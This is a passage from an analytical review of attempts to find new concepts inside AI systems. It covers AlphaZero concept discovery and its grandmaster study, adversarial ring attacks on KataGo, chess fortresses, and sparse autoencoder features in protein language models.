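The full version compares the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves, which adds inequalities and makes a meaningless answer less likely. If the preferred line avoids a concept, the method reverses the inequalities. Schut and colleagues excluded pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

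One of the layers Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 neurons, and one starting position supplies far fewer inequalities, so some vector will nearly always satisfy them all, whether or not a concept lies behind AlphaZero's choice. They say that "some or many" of the vectors represent known concepts or apply to only one position. Finding a vector is therefore almost no evidence of a concept, and the case for new concepts depends on how they filtered the vectors afterwards.

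### Teachability

The first filter tested whether a concept could help a weaker player. For each vector, Schut and colleagues looked for other positions where it ranked AlphaZero's preferred line above a rejected one. They called these positions prototypes and split them randomly into training and test sets.

The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. The researchers chose the latest version that picked the same best move as the finished program on fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They then trained it to imitate the finished program's move preferences on the training prototypes and measured how often the two agreed on the test set. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

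This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it seems to be a poor measure of how many concepts failed when someone tried to teach them.

The surviving concepts were teachable, and students learned them much faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the test positions as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

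But students taught with prototypes also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes evidently helped with chess in general, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to one particular concept. The experiment with grandmasters has the same problem.

### Novelty

The second filter was supposed to remove concepts that people already had. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games. For each set, they computed the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions they span. In layer 19, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. In layer 23, which feeds into the choice of move, the ranks were 6,544 and 6,771. They took these gaps of about 5% and 3% as a sign that AlphaZero's games might contain concepts missing from human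 ones, and searched those two layers.

One worry is that AlphaZero's positions may just be more varied than those in the human games. Schut and colleagues point out that the raw inputs had almost equal ranks, 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's. This is a weak check, because two sets of games can put the same pieces on the same squares overall and still differ greatly in which combinations occur, and the later layers respond to combinations.

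They then scored each vector by how much better they could rebuild it from AlphaZero's games than from human ones:

novelty = min ‖**v** − Σ *β*ᵢ**u**ᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖**v** − Σ *γ*ᵢ**u**ᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The vectors **u**ᵢ are basis directions calculated from the games, *k* from each set. The weights *β*ᵢ and *γ*ᵢ are chosen to make each reconstruction as close as possible. A positive score means the human games gave the worse reconstruction, and a concept passed only if its score was positive for every *k* tested. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 original candidates, about 17 or 18 would survive both filters.

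The comparison favours AlphaZero because the vectors came from its own games and should be easier to reconstruct from those games, whatever the vectors mean. It also measures only what people played, so it can miss ideas they knew. If a grandmaster considers a queen sacrifice but rejects it as too risky, the game doesn't record the idea. Both sets of activations also come from AlphaZero's network, so the calculation doesn't measure human thinking.

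### The grandmasters' scores

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together, and each player had a different set of concepts.

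The PNAS paper gives the number of puzzles each player solved:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. The PNAS table lists 7 of 15 but still gives the gain as 6 percentage points. Either way, that player solved one more puzzle than before. Five of the eleven extra solutions came from the first player.

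Of the 13 concepts, eight had higher scores after the study phase, three were unchanged and two had lower scores. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The average is right, but the standard error looks much too small. Even the least scattered set of changes that fits their counts gives a standard error of about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls gives weaker evidence. If the two were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

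### A concept that one grandmaster learned

The paper's main example is a concept on which one player's score rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster wants to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move that helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. This gives the position the grandmaster wanted, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

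That pawn matters because four moves later White can give up the queen for only a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. Most queen sacrifices lead quickly to checkmate or win the material back, but here White just carries on developing. White stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were on h7.

In the second puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen to d2, a quiet move that prepares several things, including a pawn sacrifice on b4 in front of White's own king. The grandmaster said the queen move was useful but called the idea of playing for b4 "not natural".

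Schut and colleagues describe the concept shared by the two puzzles as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit that the exact common element is "perhaps not immediately clear". They also fitted a graph linking its vector to concepts that people had already labelled, and found that the vector was connected to White's space advantage and to recapturing pieces, both familiar ideas.

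The improvement on this concept may well be luck. The four grandmasters solved roughly one in four puzzles of this kind in the first phase. A player who has that chance on each puzzle and learns nothing would score 0 of 4 and then at least 2 of 4 about 8% of the time. With 13 concepts in the study, we'd expect about one to show that pattern by chance.

In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, and illustrate it with puzzles in which AlphaZero advanced a pawn to g4 and to a4, on opposite sides of the board. The idea may be too subtle to learn from a handful of examples, or the vector may not correspond to a single idea, and the grandmaster's score would look the same in both cases.

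### Other reasons for the scores to rise

The overall improvement is harder to dismiss than the improvement on any single concept, but something other than learning the concepts could have produced it. The study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then took the same final test. The experiment with the student networks did include this comparison, and the prototypes also helped those networks on unrelated positions.

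Schut and colleagues acknowledge an additional worry about human players in the PNAS version. After seeing a dozen puzzles where the natural move was wrong, a player may start looking for unnatural ones. They argue that this should affect world-class players less, since they search for non-obvious ideas all the time. That's plausible, but someone who had worked out what sort of test it was might also improve roughly as much as the first player, who went from 0 to 5.

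At least one of the four participants already knew AlphaZero's style well. A blog post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, lists Vladimir Kramnik among them. Kramnik co-authored the 2022 study and had analysed AlphaZero's games for it.

The puzzles in the two phases may also have differed in difficulty. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random, which prevents systematic bias, but each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one easy puzzle moves the score by 25 percentage points.

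Schut and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and they did not restrict the puzzles to positions with a single best move. A grandmaster who found an equally good alternative would therefore have been marked wrong. The researchers also gave no credit for the right move with the wrong reasoning, which guards against lucky guesses but makes the score depend on somebody's judgement of the explanation.

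AlphaZero's preference between good moves can be an accident of training. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs on a position in the Ruy Lopez opening where many players consider two replies for Black equally good. One run gave the first reply a probability of 92.8% and the second 2.0%, while another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. These are the network's preferences before any search, and the puzzles used AlphaZero's full search, which should correct some of the arbitrariness. But where two moves really are equal, a player who learns to predict AlphaZero's choice would score higher on the puzzles just by learning one particular network's preference.

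Schut and colleagues acknowledge these limits more openly in the PNAS version than in the preprint, but they did not add a control group or new players. They write in the discussion that the results "should only be seen as a proof of concept", and they call the experiment a "preliminary human study" in the abstract on their Oxford group's website. They make a stronger claim in the abstract printed in PNAS, where they present the study as showing that machine-guided teaching is possible at the highest human level. They published all the puzzles, so other researchers could run the missing control, but AlphaZero's code, its games and the individual players' answers remain private.

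### New concepts or new weights?

Even if the grandmasters did learn something specific, it may not have been a new concept. The Lichess post argues that strong players often notice a familiar idea in a position but don't play it because they miss a critical move later in the line. On this view, the grandmaster who rejected the bishop move to g5 lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate. Provoking a pawn to advance and weaken the king is an old idea, as Schut and colleagues agree. It is unusual here because it makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later, which a player can find only by calculating.

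This is a good objection to the claim that a missed move reveals a missing concept, but it doesn't explain why the grandmasters improved. They can hardly have become much better at calculating between the first phase and the third. If studying AlphaZero's lines did help, it more likely changed which moves they thought worth calculating.

Schut and colleagues believe something close to this. They think the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suggest that people acquire fixed expectations about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another of their puzzles, most players would press an attack against Black's weakened king by capturing a pawn with the rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving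 its pieces to the other wing, and this slow plan is the only one that keeps the advantage. Any grandmaster has the concept of regrouping pieces, but few would think of it when the enemy king looks so vulnerable.

The answer depends partly on what counts as a concept. Schut and colleagues count "new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge" as superhuman knowledge, so a new way of weighing old ideas belongs in the machine-only part of the diagram of human and machine knowledge. It fits less naturally if a new concept means a regularity that experts had neither named nor used. The example puzzles support the weaker claim, that AlphaZero reasoned in new ways over existing knowledge, fairly well. AlphaZero found strong plans that a world-class player missed but could appreciate afterwards. It remains unproven that each vector represents one reusable idea, or that the grandmasters learned that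 idea in particular.

### Later work on chess networks

Researchers still study chess networks, but few have tried to discover new concepts in them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites only Schut and colleagues for concept discovery in its list of earlier work on neural chess engines. The more recent studies don't repeat the grandmaster experiment, but they are relevant to its assumptions.

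One of those assumptions is that a network departs from human thinking in its later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect six strategic concepts, such as knight outposts and control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level without search. Probe accuracy was as high as 85% in the early layers but typically 50–65% by layer 15 (guessing would score 50% on balanced data). Lomasov and colleagues describe the late layers as drifting toward "alien representations".

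The drop is real, but it doesn't require concepts that humans lack. The last layers have to produce a move, and by then information such as whether a knight has an outpost may no longer be needed. The probe results would be the same whether the network had discarded this information or replaced it with something deeper.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings are useless. They report that accuracy dropped by 10–20%, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. Their table shows smaller drops, from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, for probes trained on ordinary chess. With only 40 Chess960 positions per concept, some of the drop could be noise.

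A second assumption, that contrasting good lines with bad ones reveals the reason for a choice, can easily fail. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) gave language models positions that followed from Stockfish's best move and positions that followed from a weaker one. They asked the models to propose motifs, written as short programs, that were true of the first group and false of the second. One motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the groups perfectly but had little to do with why the best move was stronger.

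To catch such accidents, they added "nearby negatives", positions that begin with the same good moves before the player makes a weaker move and loses the advantage. A motif's score was its lowest accuracy across three groups of unseen positions: good ones, bad ones and nearby negatives. When Press and Golubev simply asked the models for motifs, the eight models' average scores ranged from 3.1% to 17.3%. Many motifs fitted the examples but also fitted every nearby negative.

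Schut and colleagues searched activations instead of asking language models, so these scores don't apply to their vectors. Their method has the same risk, though. They tested each concept on unseen positions that they had selected using its vector, and a vector for some incidental detail would also select positions that share that detail. Adding nearby negatives would improve their method.

Press and Golubev got better results by having the models build a library of motifs first. A motif entered the library only if it didn't largely duplicate another and, across 200,000 positions, was true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. With motifs from these libraries, the average scores rose to between 17.4% and 29.6%. Fifteen titled players compared the resulting explanations with the original ones and preferred the new ones 59.9% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%,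 so the players may have had no real preference.

Most of the motifs were familiar, such as being ahead in material or having both bishops, but a few were odd. One model counted material only in a central block of squares. Another compared the share of each side's legal moves that risked losing the moved piece. Nobody has checked whether these are new to chess players, since Press and Golubev measured uniqueness only against the motifs of other models. The method finds patterns in positions that an engine rates highly and does not show what happens inside the engine.

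In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the computations of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, into sparse features and wrote explicit rules to check what some of them respond to. A feature for checks that force the loss of a rook or queen had a precision of 71.5% but a recall of only 11.6%. They attribute such low recall to feature splitting. Because they chose which features to list, the list can't be used to estimate what share of Leela's features match human ideas.

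Their main case study shows that unusual weighting can also make a network prefer a worse move. In one position White has checkmate in a single move. Without search, Leela's network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Lin and colleagues could follow the considerations behind both moves, which were ordinary ones such as which squares a bishop controls and what a rook defends. Their interventions suggest that the network put too much weight on a defensive consideration involving one of the pawns.

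## When were game engines wrong and human experts right?

In both Go and chess, people correctly judge some positions that superhuman engines get badly wrong. The grandmaster study used AlphaZero's moves as the correct answers. Most chess players would accept that, since the best engines beat everyone. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) describes how professionals used to question an engine's assessment when they prepared, but since neural-network engines arrived, they mostly try to understand it.

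### Rings of stones in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When a group has no liberties left, the opponent captures it by removing it from the board. A group is "alive" if the opponent can't capture it, typically because it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go engine. The attacker played only against fixed copies of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first attacker won on a technicality by luring KataGo into passing too early under the scoring rules Go programs use. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a second attacker, which found a more interesting weakness.

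In one typical game, the attacker plays poorly from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. On move 20 the attacker starts a small group that soon looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, while the attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring with a simple move until move 189, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring and the game. Wang and colleagues think that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

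The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search used 4,096 visits per move, which is roughly the number of positions it examined. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at that setting. With 10 million visits per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. They also took five games KataGo had lost, went back to the last position in each where KataGo could still have won, and gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move all five times.

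The attacker is a weak player. A novice among the researchers beat it, and it ranked at about novice level on a public Go server.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which would let a human professional beat practically any opponent.

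### Tracing the fault

KataGo's creator, David Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggested why the network misjudges ring-shaped groups. It may evaluate a group by following it in every direction and adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network could count the same liberties repeatedly. A ring with three liberties, each counted three times, would look as safe as a group with nine.

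Wu admits that this is an oversimplification, but it would explain why training didn't remove the fault. Wu estimates that the method works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Even when it miscounts a ring, the ring is often alive anyway, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method. The method is a shortcut, although nothing was wrong with the training data. A probe trained to detect "alive" could score 99.9% on ordinary games without revealing the problem.

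Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring by taking a position from a real game and swapping the colour of one stone to break the ring. The swap changed the score by at most one point and did not affect which groups were alive or which moves were best. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring itself triggers the error.

They then compared the activations for the two boards. Each channel in a layer holds one number for every point on the board, and in layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed between versions of KataGo from before and after it trained on ring positions. As a control, the researchers swapped a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out.

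The comparison may have found a symptom rather than the cause. The trained and untrained networks were already clearly diverging by about layer 21, and Wang and colleagues caution that the problem may not start at layer 26. They did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement changed. The comparison also does not show that the network counts liberties repeatedly, so Wu's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

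### What the defences repaired

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked ring positions. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning, and it lost all 400 games in one test against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with rings in a different part of the board.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues,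 and all the attacks use rings.

| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original attacker, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Trained to make larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round defender | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
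| Nine-round defender | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round defender | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks that the programs had trained on. The nine-round defender, for example, lost only a few percent of games to earlier attackers in its series. But new attackers won by using rings of a different size or with different stones inside. People find these differences subtle and the new rings no harder to handle, so the networks had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

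The defences did make attacks harder, and so did more search. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. An attacker that exploited this won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits.

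Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat their ordinary convolutional network 70.44% of the time and the mixed one 23.91% of the time. However, they did not train a new attacker against the mixed network, which was the test the other defences failed.

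The networks' error in judging rings also remained high. The correct value for each point was 1 if Black owned it and −1 if White did, and the mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07 with the mixed network. A network that output 0 for every point would have an error of 1, so the mixed network did no better than that on average.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play causes this weakness, because a program that faces only its own style of play has little incentive to explore. But self-play can't be the whole explanation, because Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games to the attacker. Those networks were small and much weaker than KataGo, so they may have lost some games for other reasons, but Wu notes that rings are rare in professional games too.

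### Fortresses in chess

In a chess fortress, the side with fewer pieces can't win but can stop the other side from making progress. The physicist Roger Penrose composed an extreme example in which Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, and White has only four pawns besides the king.

The position is a draw. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are all stuck, so Black can move only the bishops. All three bishops are on dark squares and can only ever reach other dark squares, while White's pawns are all on light squares. If White just moves the king from one light square to another, Black can never give check or capture anything, even with a fourth bishop on a dark square.

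*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) collected 53 positions of this kind, including two by Penrose and many variations on them. A program solved a position if its evaluation after searching was close enough to the true result (win, draw or loss). A version of AlphaZero trained with little compute solved 3.64% of them. In the position above, its network alone predicted that White would win, but after searching, AlphaZero predicted that White would lose.

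A fully trained AlphaZero did much better but solved only 45%, even with 100 million simulations per position. It scored 97% on a standard set of strategic puzzles. Stockfish 8 solved 32% of the fortress set and Stockfish 15 solved 57%, with 20 minutes per move. Crystal, a version of Stockfish with code to detect fortresses, solved 58%, only one position more than Stockfish 15. These rates don't show how often engines misjudge ordinary positions, because people composed many of the puzzles to confuse engines.

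Engines can also mistake a win for a draw. In one variation, a web version of Stockfish rated the position as a draw, but White can win by walking the king over to capture Black's loose pawns.

Zahavy and colleagues then had the AlphaZero trained with limited compute start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. After this training, it solved 51 of the 53 fortress positions. Evidently, the network could learn the right evaluations, but its ordinary training had not included such positions.

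Like the defended Go programs, AlphaZero had learned to handle positions close to its training examples and little more, which suggests it had not learned what a fortress is. When the researchers held out 17 positions at random, AlphaZero solved 15, but a random split leaves close variations of the held-out positions in the training set. When they instead held out the three-bishop position and all its variations, AlphaZero solved only 2 of 17.

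The paper's remedy was a team of ten AlphaZero players, nine of which received a reward for reaching different positions from the others. On 55% of the fortress set, at least one player was right, ten percentage points more than AlphaZero alone. But the team's selection method, which had to pick a player without knowing the answer, reached 50%, about the same as the tenth player, which had trained without the extra reward.

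A wrong evaluation doesn't always lead to a wrong move. Datta, in the newspaper column *CHESS#1244*, points out that engines rate Penrose's position as winning for Black but easily hold the draw when they play White. Someone who only watched the engines play would therefore not notice the error in their evaluation.

Engines have improved since these tests. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a network similar to Leela's finds the only drawing move in a fortress and correctly rates the position as drawn, though this is a single chosen example. The Stockfish team announced in 2026 that version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions", but gave no fortress test results. The Stockfish 19 announcement reports a further gain in strength but doesn't mention fortresses. Stockfish 15, the newest version Zahavy and colleagues tested, dates from April 2022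 (Computer Chess Index, 2026), so its 57% is probably too low for current versions.

### How the rules settled the disagreements

These results can be checked without trusting the experts. In Go, the attacker captures the ring and wins the game, and KataGo's own evaluation soon shows that it is losing. In Penrose's position, the argument about light and dark squares covers every move Black could try, so it proves the draw without anyone playing it out. The rules of Go leave no doubt that a group has been captured, whereas philosophers can debate whether an image that fools a classifier reveals a real error.

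A longer search is weaker evidence than either of these, because its result is still an engine's estimate. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) describes a much deeper analysis of Go on a small board. Most lines that KataGo had rated as drawn kept that rating, but some other evaluations changed a lot.

### Why ratings miss rare mistakes

*PAWN* (2026) gives Stockfish 18 an Elo rating of 3692, almost a thousand points above the original Stockfish. Such ratings come from the results of whole games, so a mistake affects them only as often as it decides a game. If *E* is an engine's average score per game against an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the implied rating difference is

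*D* = 400 × log₁₀(*E* / (1 − *E*))

Suppose two engines are equally strong, so *E* = 0.5, and one then develops a blind spot that turns a win into a loss once in 10,000 games. Its average score drops to 0.4999, and its rating falls by about 0.07 points. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, so nobody would notice a drop that small.

Self-play can leave the same mistake uncorrected. AlphaZero and KataGo learn to evaluate positions from the results of their own games. If both players rate a doomed ring as safe, neither is likely to attack or defend it. The ring may then survive, and the result will seem to confirm the wrong evaluation. Penrose's position would hardly ever come up in self-play, because Black can get three bishops on dark squares only by promoting at least two pawns to bishops instead of queens.

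An opponent who knows about an engine's blind spot can repeatedly steer games into positions that expose it. Rings of stones rarely decide games between ordinary players, but Wang and colleagues' attacker aimed for one in game after game.

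## What do protein features that match no annotation turn out to be?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists learn what it does from experiments or infer it from similar proteins. When a feature disagrees with a label, researchers usually check another database, but every database is incomplete, so the check can't settle the disagreement the way the rules of Go can.

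ESM-2 and other protein language models learn from amino acid chains alone. Researchers compare these models' features mainly with Swiss-Prot and two other databases, InterPro and CATH. InterPro pools labels from many sources, including Pfam, a collection of protein families. CATH sorts protein domains by shape and ancestry, partly with software and partly by hand.

### How many features match a label

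Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 SAE features per layer that matched a Swiss-Prot category, covering up to 143 categories. At most 46 of the network's individual neurons per layer matched a category, covering up to 15 categories.

Part of the gap between 46 matching neurons and 2,548 matching features arises because a layer has only 320 neurons but 10,240 features. The matches make up 14% of the neurons and 25% of the features. The number of categories matched is a more informative comparison, because 320 neurons would have been enough to cover all 143.

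The 25% figure seems inconsistent with their report that Swiss-Prot categories label less than 20% of features across layers. The best layer may be well above average, or the larger count may include some features more than once, since they describe counting feature-category pairs. Either way, about three-quarters or more of the features in every layer matched no category on the list.

A longer list of categories doesn't necessarily let researchers label more features. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold, compares features with 9,276 Swiss-Prot categories. These include thousands of protein families and terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. Only 13.7% of the features in the model's folding memory received a label, along with 21.3% of those in its input from ESM-C, another protein language model. These percentages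 aren't directly comparable with Simon and Zou's because the matching rules differ.

Missing labels can't explain most of the unmatched features. Suppose a feature fires on every member of a category and nowhere else, but the database lacks the label for a share *m* of the members. The feature's measured precision is 1 − *m* and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2(1 − *m*) / (2 − *m*)

If a feature detects a category perfectly, its F1 score stays above 0.5, Simon and Zou's cutoff, until two-thirds of the category's members lack labels. A reviewed database would therefore have to be very incomplete to hide a feature that detects a listed category well. Missing labels can explain why some individual features match no annotation, but they can hardly explain thousands of them.

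### False positives that were missing labels

The best-documented surprises come from features that do match a category but also fire on a few proteins without the label.

The Nudix feature, f/939, is one of these. It fires strongly on B2GFH1, which lacks the Nudix label, but every other protein on which it fires strongly has the label. The amino acids around the firing position in B2GFH1 closely resemble the labelled motifs. InterPro confirms only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, so the evidence for its exact position is where the feature fires and how closely the amino acids there match.

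Feature f/436 fires along about 80 amino acids in peptidase S1 domains, which belong to a large family of protein-cutting enzymes. It also fires on a protein that Swiss-Prot doesn't label as having this domain, and InterPro again confirms that the domain is somewhere in the protein.

In both cases, the label was missing from Swiss-Prot but already public in the second database, so neither is a discovery. The second database also isn't fully independent evidence, because most InterPro labels come from software that recognises sequence patterns, and ESM-2 learned from sequence patterns too. Both could be wrong about a protein that had lost its function but kept the telltale sequence.

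Simon and Zou go further with feature f/9046, on weaker evidence. It fires in bacterial glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. Most of these proteins have a written description of that activity but no marked binding sites. In one protein, Swiss-Prot does mark where the enzyme binds its sugar donor and a magnesium ion, and each marked amino acid is next to one on which the feature fires. Simon and Zou use this protein to suggest binding sites in the others. They say that the suggestions need further validation, and no second database has confirmed them. Even if correct, the suggestions would only identify new locations for a familiar kind of site.

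Simon and Zou write that false positives "often indicate missing annotations", but three examples are too few to establish how often. Curators would need to judge a random sample of false positives, including unremarkable ones.

### A motif without a category

Feature f/8386 fires on hexapeptide beta helices, coils in which a pattern of six amino acids repeats, in proteins with a variety of functions. Swiss-Prot has no category for this structure, rather than just missing the label on one protein. The feature picks out a real structure, but one that biologists have known about since the 1990s.

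For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude information about proteins on which the feature fired at different strengths and asked it to describe the pattern. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual strength was 0.72. Accuracy depended very little on how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot category, which suggests that many unmatched features respond to something consistent.

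The test is fairly lenient because Claude had to predict only each protein's peak activation. A description could score well by naming the right protein family, without identifying what the feature responds to within the protein.

Generated descriptions are also a poor way to find new concepts. Setlur and colleagues point out that these descriptions depend on the existing literature about the proteins. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in one SAE for ESMC, a newer model. If every feature gets a biological description, having one doesn't show whether a feature is a known pattern, a new one, or noise.

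### Searching for missing labels automatically

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) presents a pipeline for finding missing labels. The pipeline compares each feature with more than 20 sources of labels, checks whether the feature picks out the same shape in different proteins, and has a language model write a description.

For the shape check, the pipeline superimposes the regions around the places where the feature fires. Setlur and colleagues describe these regions as 100 amino acids long and the measure of similarity as the root-mean-square deviation:

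RMSD = √( (1/*N*) Σ ‖**a**ᵢ − **b**ᵢ‖² )

Here **a**ᵢ and **b**ᵢ are the positions of the *i*-th matching points in the two structures, and *N* is the number of such points. A small value means the shapes nearly coincide. If a feature picks out one shape in 20 proteins and 19 of them have the same CATH label, that label is probably missing from the twentieth.

The pipeline found at least 491 missing CATH labels at the level of topology, which describes a domain's overall fold. Comparing shapes is a better check than finding similar sequences, but by design the pipeline finds only new instances of known folds. The count is also hard to judge without knowing how many of the proposed labels are wrong.

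CATH labels are missing on a far larger scale than this. *CATHe* describes a classifier, trained directly on CATH categories, that labelled 4.62 million Pfam domains that had no CATH label. The researchers kept only predictions with an expected error rate below 0.5%. When they checked some of the human domains against predicted structures, the structures supported 90.86% of the labels. The other 9% needn't all be wrong, but they are far enough above 0.5% to be a reason for caution about expected error rates. Structures now arrive too fast for manual labelling, largely because of AlphaFold (Mouret and Abbass, 2025, *CATHe2*). When a feature fires on a familiar fold that CATH hasn't labelled, the default explanation should therefore be a missing label.

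Silberg and colleagues also ran their features on metagenomic proteins, whose sequences come from DNA in environmental samples such as soil or seawater. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) picked out consistent shapes in these proteins. Using those features, the researchers matched at least 8,077 uncharacterised proteins to characterised ones. Setlur and colleagues instead tested whether a protein's local shape predicted where a feature fired, and 376 features in layer 4 passed on metagenomic proteins. A match gives biologists a useful first guess about an unknown protein, but it identifies a shape already known from other proteins.

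### Parts of known domains

New concepts may be more likely to turn up inside domains biologists have already labelled. Setlur and colleagues describe four features that all match InterPro's label for one domain, which is shared by histidine kinases and the protein HSP90. In one example protein, one feature fires on the outer thirds of a helix-rich region and another on its middle third. Of the other two, one fires on the connecting stretches and the other on the next helical region. When these features fired on the same protein, their positions usually didn't overlap.

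Biologists may have no name for some of these parts of a domain. But the divisions may also result from feature splitting, and a different dictionary might divide the domain elsewhere. To show that a part is a real biological unit, researchers would need evidence that it does something its neighbours don't.

Local shape only weakly explains many unlabelled features. Setlur and colleagues scored how well shape predicts when a feature fires, on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.01 and perfect prediction gets 1. In layer 4, 82% of the features with a significant link to shape scored below 0.3.

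### Features that recognise families

Many features detect membership in a protein family. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that ESM-2 represents a protein with a mix of generic and family-specific features. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) also linked many features to families and to Gene Ontology terms. In *RumiFold*, most of the labelled features detect a family or domain by firing on just a few amino acids in each member.

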